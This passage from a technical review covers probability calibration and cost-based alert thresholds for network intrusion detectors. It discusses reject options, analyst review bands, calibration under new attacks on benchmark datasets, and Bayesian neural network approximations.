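If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the alert threshold is a probability of 0.5. If a miss costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to 1/11, or 0.091, and the operator should raise alerts even for some flows that are probably harmless. Elkan compares this to refusing a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Costs can also differ from case to case. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed attack costs 1,000 on a payment server and 2 on a printer, the thresholds are 0.001 and 0.33.

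The same inequality applies to the detector whose alerts each have a 2% chance of being a real attack. At $r = 10$, missing all 20 attacks in a day without the detector costs 200 units. The detector reduces the cost of misses to 2 units but adds 1,000 units of false alarms, so switching it off would be cheaper. It is worth running only when a miss costs more than about 50 times as much as a false alarm.

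A team that adjusts both weights and thresholds can also count the same cost twice. Elkan proved that keeping only one in ten benign training examples makes a threshold of 0.5 act like a threshold of 1/11. A team that rebalances its data this way and also lowers the alert threshold to 1/11 has in effect set $r$ to 100. Elkan recommends training on the original data and applying the cost threshold to the resulting probabilities, partly because rebalancing had little effect on the standard decision-tree and Bayesian methods of the time.

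In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated these choices on UNSW-NB15, treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The first two rules below use raw scores and the third uses calibrated ones.

| Alert when the score reaches | Logistic regression: misses | False alarms | Cost | Random forest: misses | False alarms | Cost |
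|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| 0.091, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Each "analyst" in the simulation is a fixed threshold, not a person. Because the third rule changes both the threshold and the scores, the results do not separate the benefit of calibration from that of a lower threshold. A safety rule that escalates any flow with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55 could not have changed the results, since all such flows are already above the 0.091 threshold.

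The fall in cost is also due in large part to the dataset. The usual UNSW-NB15 test file has 37,000 benign flows and more than 45,000 attacks. If Chowdhury and Tanvir used that file, raising an alert for every flow would have cost 37,000, less than logistic regression's 43,256. Only the random forest clearly beats that rule. On Axelsson's site, an alert for every record would cost almost a million units a day.

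### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A third option is to abstain and have an analyst look at the flow, at a cost of $c$. If the analyst always reaches the right answer, the expected cost is $c$ whatever the flow turns out to be. Let the automatic response now be to block the flow, with a wrongly blocked flow costing 1 unit. Review is cheaper than ignoring the flow when $c < rp$, and cheaper than blocking it when $c < 1-p$, so the analyst should see every flow for which

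$$\frac{c}{r} < p < 1-c$$

With $r = 10$ and $c = 0.2$, the software ignores flows below 0.02, blocks those above 0.8 and passes on everything between.

| Attack probability | Cost of ignoring | Cost of review | Cost of blocking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.99 | Ignore |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.95 | Review |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | Block |

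The flow whose score dropped from 0.99 to 0.2% after correction falls well inside the "ignore" range. On that detector's uncorrected scale, the review band runs from 0.99902 to 0.999995.

This is a version of Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its basic form, all errors cost the same, and the system rejects a case (declines to classify it) when the probability of the most likely class is too low. For two classes and a review cost of $c$, the band is then symmetrical, from $c$ to $1-c$. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derived the condition for a band to exist when errors have unequal costs. In the units used here, review must cost less than $r/(1+r)$, which is 0.91 for $r = 10$. At higher review costs there is no band, and the single threshold, 1/11 for that $r$, applies.

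Real analysts make mistakes, and if they miss one in ten of the attacks they review, the cost of review rises from 0.2 to $0.2 + p$ and the upper limit of the review band drops from 0.8 to 0.4. More of the likely attacks should then be blocked without review, because blocking stops every attack in this model.

Analysts also have limited time. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) cites a median of 20 to 30 alerts an hour. At 25 an hour, one analyst clears 200 in an eight-hour shift, or 2% of the 10,000 daily alerts in the surveys that Moran cites. Pietraszek noticed that the assumed review cost strongly affected how many cases the classifier passed to people. He proposed an alternative that caps the share of reviewed cases at what people can handle and minimises the cost of errors on the rest. A team can get a similar effect by raising $c$ until analysts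 can clear the queue in a shift. At $c = 0.5$, the band shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.5.

Waiting is another response to a doubtful signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies for when to respond to signals, because responding to every one is too expensive when few users are attackers, and ignoring them makes the detector useless.

Chow's rule is optimal only with the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers exact probabilities impossible to obtain in practice and favours choosing two thresholds directly from the ROC curve, as Pietraszek does. This method needs the detector's scores only to rank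 the flows, but the best thresholds still depend on the costs and the base rate of attacks.

The rule also sends only flows in the ambiguous band for review, so nobody looks at an unfamiliar attack that scores 0.001. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) therefore proposes leaving a login event unclassified unless the classifier is confident and the event lies close to training examples of the predicted category. The paper does not evaluate this proposal, so it is unclear whether the distance test catches new threats.

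### Does the detector know which labels are doubtful?

Abstention helps only if the detector makes mistakes more often on the flows it declines to classify than on the rest. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed checking this by sorting the test cases by uncertainty, removing the most uncertain 10%, measuring accuracy on the remainder, and repeating with larger shares removed.

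Suppose a detector makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 flows. If the 100 most uncertain flows include 30 of the mistakes, accuracy on the other 900 rises from 95% to 97.8%. Removing 100 flows at random would take out about five mistakes and leave accuracy at about 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) explains that as more flows are removed, starting with the most uncertain, accuracy should keep rising if the uncertainty is informative and stay nearly flat if it is random.

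Talpini and colleagues drew these curves for intrusion detectors on familiar kinds of traffic. At low rejection rates, accuracy rose for every model. When the researchers kept only the most certain flows, the accuracy of standard neural networks fell, so mistakes were relatively common among their most confident labels. The curves kept rising for a random forest and for Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of their weights.

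Like a ROC curve, this curve measures how well the scores are ordered, not how well they are calibrated. It can also mislead when attacks are rare. If 1% of flows are attacks, a detector can reach 100% accuracy on the flows it labels itself by sending every attack to an analyst and labelling the rest benign. This may be sensible, or it may mean that the detector cannot recognise attacks. Separate curves for the precision and recall of the attack class show the difference.

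A low error rate can be just as uninformative if it counts errors as a share of all alerts. Li defines the rate of wrong automatic decisions as the share of alerts the system acts on multiplied by its error rate on those alerts. A system can therefore meet a 5% target by acting on 5% of alerts and being wrong every time, or by never acting. In one of Li's training runs, a classifier met its target without acting on any alerts, though this did not recur when Li retrained the model. The share of alerts handled automatically has to be reported alongside the error rate.

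### A second model that predicts the first one's mistakes

A team can train a second model to predict when the detector is wrong, instead of relying on the detector's own scores. Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* with a detector called ODXU. In ODXU, a neural network compresses the first 1,500 bytes of a packet's content into 12 numbers, and XGBoost assigns a class from those numbers.

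They compared two simple measures of uncertainty with three second models, each trained to predict whether the detector's label was wrong (1) or right (0). The simple measures are the gap between the two highest class scores and the entropy of the scores, which is largest when all classes score equally. Each second model receives the detector's 12 inputs plus extra information, such as the detector's sorted scores, or SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the label.

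The table compares two methods, the gap between the top two scores and the second model that uses SHAP values. "Caught" is the share of mistakes, or of unseen attacks, that each method flags when it wrongly flags 5% of the other cases.

| Task and dataset | Area under ROC curve: gap | Second model | Caught: gap | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, CIC-IDS2017 | 0.895 | 0.925 | 0.401 | 0.536 |
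| Mistakes, ACI-IoT-2023 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| Unseen attack, CIC-IDS2017 | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.212 | 0.145 |
| Unseen attack, ACI-IoT-2023 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.435 | 0.590 |

The second model is moderately better than the simple gap at finding mistakes. If a detector makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 labels, the CIC-IDS2017 figures imply that analysts would find 161 of them by checking the 646 cases flagged by the second model, and 120 by checking the 605 flagged by the simple gap.

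The results for unseen attacks are mixed. Tran and colleagues withheld denial-of-service attacks from training on CIC-IDS2017. The second model had a larger area under the curve but caught fewer of these attacks at the 5% limit, which is the comparison that matters to a busy team. This result contradicts their conclusion that second models consistently outperform the simple measures. A second model learns from mistakes on known classes, so it has no examples of the mistakes that a new attack will cause.

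The second model's output also needs base-rate correction before it can be read as a probability of error, because Tran and colleagues trained these models on five correct labels for every wrong one. Even if the output is calibrated on that mixture, a value of 0.5 means a 13% chance of error for a detector that is wrong 3% of the time.

### Several alerts, one intruder

Many serious attacks are campaigns in which the intruder scans for a weak server, breaks in, looks around, installs tools and then copies data. An analyst wants the probability that a group of alerts belongs to one such campaign, and calibrated probabilities for the individual alerts do not determine that probability.

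If three alerts each have a calibrated probability of 0.3 and are independent, the chance that all three are real is 0.027 and the chance that at least one is real is 0.66. If instead one hidden cause makes them all real or all false, both chances are 0.3. The individual scores are equally well calibrated in both cases, but they do not show how the alerts depend on one another.

When attacks are rare, the probability of an attack after two alerts can depend heavily on whether the alerts' errors are independent. An alert from a detector with a detection rate of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. If the initial probability is 2 in 100,000, one alert raises it to about 2%. A second alert with independent errors raises it to about 95%. If whatever triggers the first alert, such as a misconfigured backup job, always triggers the second too, the probability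 stays at about 2%.

Even three real attacks may come from three unrelated people. Heinzl and Nissl point out that a claim about a campaign depends on when events occurred, their order across machines, which users and processes they involve, and whether any records are missing. The order can be uncertain because clocks can disagree. In a 2007 study they cite, only 74% of about 8,000 web servers had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock.

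Cao built a system, PULSAR, that scores events jointly instead of one at a time. It uses a factor graph, a model that multiplies many small functions, each scoring how well a few events fit a stage of an attack. PULSAR learned those functions from past incidents at the computing centre. Querying the operating system's version or compiling a program in temporary memory means little alone, but a scan followed by such a query and then such a compilation had occurred often in past attacks. Treating repetitive events alone as signs of an attack gave a false-positive rate of 87%.

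PULSAR was trained on 60 past attacks and identified 91.7% of another 60 before any data loss. In a separate test with ten staged attacks mixed into live traffic, it stopped eight before the intruder compromised the system and all ten before data left the system. These results show that combining events helps detection at one site, but not that a campaign probability of 0.9 from such a model would be right nine times in ten. With 120 incidents in a decade, there are few cases to check this against.

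### When a ranking is enough

Some decisions can be made from a ranking of alerts, without probabilities. Suppose a team can review 200 alerts a day, every missed attack does the same harm and every review takes the same time. The team does best by reviewing the 200 alerts most likely to be attacks. Any score that ranks the alerts in the same order selects the same 200, even if it is uncalibrated. Correcting a two-class detector for a new base rate preserves this order, so it doesn't change which alerts the team reviews.

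A fixed threshold needs only slightly more. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule depends only on which side of each limit a probability falls, so with a limit of 0.8, true values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A team can also find the cut-off with the lowest cost on an uncalibrated score by trying several on labelled traffic. Elkan suggests this for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases well even though their probabilities are too extreme. The labelled traffic must have the same base rate as live traffic, or the team must reweight it to match. Without reweighting, at 2 attacks per 100,000 flows, a sample with 100 attacks contains five million flows.

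Ranking alerts by score alone is not enough when severity varies. The team should then sort by probability multiplied by the cost of a miss. An alert with a probability of 0.1 on a machine where a miss costs 10 units has an expected loss of 1.0, and one with a probability of 0.4 where a miss costs 2 units has an expected loss of 0.8, so the team should investigate the first alert before the second. An uncalibrated detector might score them 0.02 and 0.5. These scores still rank the two alerts correctly by probability, but the products become 0.2 and 1.0, which puts the wrong alert at the top of the queue.

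Merging alerts from two detectors is similarly difficult, because a score of 0.7 from one may indicate a less likely attack than a 0.6 from the other. A ranking also has a top 200 even on a day with no attacks, so a manager cannot tell from it whether the two-hundredth alert was worth opening or whether the team needs another analyst.

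## Calibration when new attacks appear

The formula for moving a score to a new base rate assumes that attacks and benign traffic each look the same as before. This assumption fails in real networks when known kinds of traffic change or when attacks arrive that were not in the training data. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression each produce a recalibration map, a function that corrects a detector's scores. Whether a map can repair the scores depends on what has changed.

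### What a recalibration map can repair

A new base rate is the easiest change to correct for. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, defines label shift as a change in class proportions while the traffic within each class keeps the same distribution. The base-rate formula covers this case. In a simulated example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), this kind of correction restored near-perfect calibration, and estimated class proportions worked almost as well as the true ones.

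A team can estimate the new base rate without labels, but the estimate is so sensitive to the false-positive rate that it is of little use on most networks. Suppose a detector had a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on old data, and now flags 6% of traffic. If $b'$ is the new base rate, then $0.90\,b' + 0.05\,(1-b') = 0.06$, which gives a base rate of 1.2%. If the false-positive rate has risen to 0.055, the true base rate is only 0.6%. When there are 2 attacks per 100,000 flows, an error of 0.00002 in the false-positive rate is as large as the base rate.

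Changes in known traffic are harder. Under what Moreo calls covariate shift, the mix of features changes but the probability of an attack given the features does not. A real model often needs correction under this shift, though a perfect one would not. Suppose the flows that score 0.9 are half web traffic and half file transfers, and that 80% of the web flows and all of the file transfers are attacks. The score is right on average. If the web flows triple, only 85% of flows with that score are attacks. A map fitted to labelled examples of the new mixture would lower 0.9 to 0.85. Without new labels, a team can give more weight to the old calibration examples that look most like current traffic. Moreo describes estimating these weights by training a second classifier to separate old data from new.

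Sometimes the meaning of the features changes too, for example when new backup software makes transfers that look like data theft. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this concept shift and describes it as hard to adapt to, because the relationship between features and labels has changed in an unknown way.

When a new attack appears, a team has no old labelled examples of it to reweight. The theory in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) requires every class to be present in the original data, and according to *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022), traditional label-shift methods fail when a new class appears.

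Labels for the new attack can be used to recalibrate a detector's scores, but recalibration cannot separate flows that have the same score. Suppose a two-class detector gives 1,000 flows an attack score of 0.01, and 200 of them are a new kind of attack. A recalibration map can raise the score to 0.20, which is calibrated, but all 1,000 flows still have the same score, so any threshold selects all of them for review or none. Separating the 200 attacks from the other 800 flows requires retraining the detector or using different features. Recalibration can help more when the detector has several classes, because the new attacks may score slightly higher for one of the known attack classes, and a separate calibration curve for that class can enlarge the difference.

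### Early results from images and advertisements

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how shift affects calibration. They trained neural networks on images, text and advertising data, then altered the test inputs by increasing amounts. For images, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images gave a low ECE for mild distortions, but the ECE rose significantly as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starting points, were the most robust to shift on most tasks.

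The advertising data resemble flow records more closely than images do. Each of the 37 million examples has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the task is to predict whether a user clicks. Ovadia and colleagues replaced some categories at random to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. On these altered data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

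They also showed networks trained on handwritten digits a set of images that were not digits. Most methods gave these images high confidence.

### Alalawi's test on two benchmarks

Alalawi's ECE figures in the section on calibration came from held-out parts of the training files. Alalawi also tested the same logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on the official test files of NSL-KDD (22,544 records) and UNSW-NB15 (82,332 records). The NSL-KDD test file contains 17 types of attack that do not occur in training. Each belongs to one of four broad categories that the models are trained on, so it can still be given a correct label. The UNSW-NB15 test file has the same nine attack families as its training file.

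The table gives the top-label ECE before any correction and after two attempts at repair.

| Dataset and model | Held-out training data | Official test file | Test file, temperature fitted on training data | Test file, isotonic fitted on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| NSL-KDD, random forest | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.064 |
| NSL-KDD, XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
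| UNSW-NB15, logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.009 |

On NSL-KDD, detectors with almost no calibration error became badly overconfident. On UNSW-NB15 the error stayed small, and for the random forest it fell slightly. Both test files differ clearly from their training files, since another random forest that Alalawi trained to tell training records from test records had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15. Alalawi concludes that calibration depends more on whether the traffic contains unfamiliar attacks than on how far it has shifted.

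This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new attacks, because the class proportions also differ between NSL-KDD's training and test files. Remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to an account on a machine, make up less than 1% of the training file and 13% of the test file.

For XGBoost on NSL-KDD, the class-wise error was largest for benign traffic, at 0.203, because the detector gave many attacks a high benign score. The error for remote-to-local attacks was 0.116, and the detector recognised only 8% of them. User-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights, had an error of 0.002, although the detector recognised only 10% of them. The test file contains only 67 user-to-root records, too few for the missed attacks to raise the error much.

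### Recalibrating with old and new data

Calibration maps fitted on held-out training data did not correct the NSL-KDD scores. Temperature scaling made almost no difference to XGBoost and left the random forest worse calibrated. The forest was slightly underconfident on familiar traffic, so the fitted temperature sharpened its scores, but those scores were already too high on the test file.

Alalawi then fitted the maps on a quarter of the official test file (5,636 labelled records for NSL-KDD) and evaluated them on the rest. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE by more than 60% for all three models. With XGBoost, recall rose from 0.08 to 0.55 on remote-to-local attacks and from 0.64 to 0.77 on probes, which include port scans.

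Recall on benign traffic fell from 0.97 to 0.95, so the false-positive rate rose from about 3% to 5%. That is a small loss in a test file where 57% of records are attacks. On a network with a million benign flows a day, it would add 20,000 false alerts daily.

Much smaller samples also reduced the error. With 100 labelled records from the test file, the ECE for XGBoost fell from 0.206 to 0.047. With 500 it fell to 0.035, and larger samples did not steadily improve it. But each sample of 100 contained 43 benign records, 33 denial-of-service attacks, 11 probes, 13 remote-to-local attacks and no user-to-root attacks. Each also covered only 4 to 8 of the 17 new attack types. A low overall ECE is therefore no evidence that the scores are reliable for user-to-root attacks or for the 9 to 13 missing types.

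A sample like this is also harder to collect than its size suggests. Alalawi drew each sample to match the class proportions of the test file, which is possible only when the labels are already known. Attacks on a live network are too rare to find by labelling random flows, so a team would have to find most of them through other alerts or investigations, which tend to miss attacks that look benign.

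### Attacks that resemble benign traffic

To study unseen attacks more directly, Alalawi removed one attack family at a time from the UNSW-NB15 training data and trained a two-class XGBoost detector on the rest. For six of the seven families tested, the detector still flagged at least 98% of the attacks in the omitted family. For example, it gave high attack scores to worms and denial-of-service attacks when each was left out of training.

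The exception was Fuzzers, attacks that send random or malformed data to a program to make it fail. Recall on Fuzzers was 0.90 when they were in the training data and 0.40 when they were not. The detector gave them an average benign score of 0.59.

Fuzzers were also the family most like normal traffic. A classifier trained to separate them from benign flows had an area under the ROC curve of 0.942, compared with at least 0.997 for every other family. Shellcode and Worms were slightly more distinct from the other families than Fuzzers were, and the detector still caught them, so being unlike other attacks did not explain the failure. Because only one family failed, similarity to normal traffic is associated with the failure but not shown to cause it. The association fits the warning in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) that new attacks,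 unlike pictures of new objects, need not look clearly different from the training data.

Recalibration did not restore detection of Fuzzers. Even with labelled Fuzzers in the recalibration sample, recall at the default threshold fell from 0.40 to 0.34. Many benign flows had scores similar to those of the Fuzzers, so no recalibration map could separate them.

### What the miscalibration costs

Alalawi also calculated the average cost per flow on the NSL-KDD test file, with a false alarm costing 1 unit and a miss costing 5, 10 or 20. The "cost threshold" in the table is the $1/(1+r)$ rule from the previous section. The tuned threshold is the one with the lowest cost on the labelled sample used for recalibration.

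| Model and cost of a miss | Raw score, threshold 0.5 | Raw score, cost threshold | Raw score, tuned threshold | Recalibrated score, cost threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 5 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| XGBoost, 10 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| XGBoost, 20 | 3.93 | 3.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Random forest, 5 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Random forest, 10 | 2.12 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
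| Random forest, 20 | 4.23 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

About 43% of the flows are benign, so raising an alert for every flow would give a cost of 0.43. At a cost ratio of 10, the raw XGBoost score gives a cost almost four times as high, even with the theoretically correct threshold of 0.091. At least a fifth of the attacks must have had scores below that threshold.

Recalibration reduces the cost to 0.13, but so does tuning the threshold on the raw score. For the random forest, the tuned threshold gives a lower cost at every ratio. Nearly all of the reduction therefore comes from setting the threshold well, and a team that makes only one yes-or-no decision could skip recalibration.

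When costs differ between machines, calibrated scores let a team calculate each threshold instead of tuning it. Recalibration also corrected the scores for individual attack classes, which a single threshold on the total attack score cannot do. *CALIBURN* (Youssef, 2026) describes a detector for continuous traffic that calibrates its scores with isotonic regression and calculates the alert threshold from costs and an alert budget that the operator supplies in advance.

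The advantage depends on how accurate the calibration is near the threshold. At a ratio of 20, the recalibrated random forest has a cost of 0.35, not much lower than that of raising an alert for every flow. The figures also depend on the high proportion of attacks in the test file. A detector with a cost of 0.13 could still raise false alarms on up to 30% of benign flows, too many for any analyst to handle on a live network.

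### Traffic in time order

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) tests the effects of elapsed time and new attacks separately. It uses CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, which contains 14 kinds of attack recorded over ten days. In one test, models were trained on the earliest 60% of each class and tested on the latest 40%. Their macro-F1, the F1 score averaged equally over classes, was about 0.8, as good as on a random split. Another test split the data at a single point in time, so seven attack families appeared only in the test data. Macro-F1 fell to 0.02, and the ECE was between 0.73 and 0.83.

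Unlike the zero recall on the seven families, the high ECE was avoidable. It means that the wrong labels came with high confidence, which agrees with Alalawi's result on NSL-KDD.

However, the size of the error depends on how many of the test flows were unseen attacks. On a live network, where such attacks are rare, the ECE could stay near zero even if the detector missed all of them.

The same study trained a random forest on the 2018 data and tested it on two recordings from CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset of distributed denial-of-service attacks. The initial ECE was above 0.9 on both. Platt scaling, fitted on the earliest 10% of each recording, reduced it to 0.11 on the first and 0.02 on the second. The correlation between predicted and true labels (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose to only 0.26 on the first recording but reached 0.71 on the second. Before recalibration, the scores already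 ranked flows well on the second recording, but the threshold was in the wrong place. On the first, they ranked flows badly. A low ECE after recalibration did not distinguish the two cases. About 97% of these flows were attacks, so even a constant score of 0.97 would have been well calibrated.

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* found a similar gap between ranking performance and detection rate. In a replay of 703,000 flows, the area under the ROC curve was 0.84 to 0.86, but the detector caught only 8% of attacks at a fixed threshold.

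Known attack types can also change enough that a detector misses them. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) trained a detector on the 2017 data and tested it on the 2018 data. Its F1 score for distributed denial of service was 0.0, although both datasets contain such attacks. Retraining can correct errors that a calibration map cannot. When the researchers retrained the detector on selected labelled flows, its F1 score for password guessing against file servers rose from 0.0 to 0.51, and it reached 0.71 when they added artificially generated examples.

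There is less evidence from real networks. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) collected two months of traffic from an enterprise network and found that 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows in the second month, about 3%, had shifted from the first. This supports the view that familiar traffic usually changes slowly, but the figure comes from one network over a short period and does not measure calibration.

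Malware researchers have longer records. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested classifiers on 30 months of real Android apps in time order, with 400 newly labelled apps a month for retraining. On their main dataset, every method's F1 score declined, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. The 400 apps that a method was least sure of contained at most 31% of that month's mistakes, compared with 12% for a random choice. One method was wrong on 17% of its most confident labels, about twice the typical error rate. Even monthly retraining did not keep the confidence scores reliable. However, performance did not decline this way on some older datasets, and results for apps may not apply to network flows.

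Alalawi's benchmarks don't show how large the effect is on a working network, because both are simulated and contain an unrealistically high share of attacks. Recorded traffic can also contain accidental clues to which flows are attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy* cites an audit of CIC-IDS2017 in which a single feature, such as a flow duration of zero, could identify some attacks. A detector that learned such a clue would be accurate and well calibrated on that dataset but fail elsewhere. A live test would avoid these problems, but it needs correct labels for attacks that nobody recognised at the time.

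### Calibrating on benign traffic alone

Some companies avoid estimating the probability of an attack. Cisco's *Consistent Security Model Deployment with FPR Calibration* argues that this probability is unstable because attackers change tactics when detectors improve, so a training set contains only past attacks. Its method instead converts each score into a false-positive rate, the share of benign traffic that would score at least as high. A customer who accepts false alarms on 1 in 1,000 benign requests then gets about the same rate after every model update.

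The method needs many benign examples but no attack examples. By Cisco's rule of thumb, estimating a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 50% takes about 16,000 benign samples, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 160,000. The method also assumes that benign traffic stays fairly constant. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), the accompanying paper, describes benign traffic as comparatively stable and malicious traffic as changing rapidly.

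A false-positive rate cannot replace the probability in the cost rule, because it does not indicate how common attacks are or how many of them reach a given score. The rate can also stay on target while detection fails. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested an anomaly detector on recordings made in different years at a water-treatment testbed. On the 2017 data, false alarms rose to three or four an hour. After recalibration, the false-alarm rate stayed on target in the 2019 data, but the detector could no longer find the anomalies.

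## Bayesian neural networks and their approximations

A detector may give a flow an attack score of 0.5 because half the similar flows in its training data were attacks, or because the training data contained no similar flows. A recalibration map receives only the score, so it treats the two cases alike. Bayesian neural networks offer a way to separate them. They average the predictions of many networks that fit the training data, and an analyst can use the spread of those predictions alongside the score.

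### Averaging over many networks

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training ends with one setting of them, whereas the Bayesian approach keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings $w$. It begins with a prior, $p(w)$, which describes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

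$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

To classify a new flow $x$, the method averages the predictions of all the settings, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, write this average as

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose only two settings are possible and the prior gives each a probability of 0.5. If the training labels are four times as probable under the first setting, the posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first setting gives a new flow an attack probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, the average weighted by the posterior is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

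An ordinary network is the special case in which one setting of the weights has all the posterior probability. The usual prior, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$, has the same effect as adding the sum of the squared weights, divided by $2\tau^2$, to the loss in ordinary training (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026, *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*).

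Nobody can compute the average exactly for a network of practical size, because the integral has no closed-form solution. A small detector with 78 inputs, 64 hidden units and three classes has 5,251 weights, so trying only ten values for each would mean evaluating $10^{5251}$ networks. The posterior also has many separate peaks. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes $w$ but leaves every prediction the same, so reordering the 64 units alone gives about $10^{89}$ equivalent versions of any solution.

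Practical methods therefore replace the integral with an average over a manageable number of settings, or draws, $w_1, \dots, w_N$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

### Five approximations to the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to drawing from the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compare it to a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior density. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps using the slope of the surface, and proposes the end point as the next draw. It then accepts or rejects the proposal with a test that corrects for the error in the small steps. If the process runs long enough, the accepted points are draws from the true posterior, whatever its shape.

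Each small step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) requires a calculation over the whole training set, and longer steps save little computation because the acceptance test rejects more proposals. When Izmailov and colleagues made the steps fifty times longer, the average acceptance rate fell from 72% to 12.5%. They ran their experiments on 512 specialised chips and present HMC as a research tool that requires too much computation for everyday use.

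Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the mean and spread of each Gaussian to minimise a sum that Huang and colleagues call the free energy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\text{training loss}\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior, and the constant $\beta$ scales this term. For one weight with mean $m$ and spread $s$, and a prior with mean 0 and spread 1, the divergence is $(m^2 + s^2 - 1)/2 - \ln s$. It is zero if the weight's distribution stays at the prior and 1.93 if training moves it to a mean of 0.5 with a spread of 0.1. Training narrows a weight's distribution only when doing so improves the fit by more than it increases the second term.

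The method is fast, but separate Gaussians cannot represent dependence between weights. Suppose two weights each have a true spread of 1 and a correlation of −0.99, because the data fix their sum but not their difference. The best pair of independent Gaussians gives each a spread of only 0.14, which greatly understates the uncertainty in each weight.

Monte Carlo dropout needs almost no change to an existing network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on during prediction, so that repeated passes of the same flow give different outputs, which serve as the draws. This is a form of variational inference with an unusual $q$, in which units are either on or off. The developer usually chooses in advance what share of units to switch off, and that choice affects how much the outputs vary.

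The networks in a deep ensemble train separately from different random starting points, so they tend to settle on different peaks of the posterior. An ensemble can therefore represent several peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot, but it does not show how wide each peak is. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who argue for sampling methods in *Position*, call ensembles a strong baseline but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) notes that storing and running several networks is a problem on devices with little memory.

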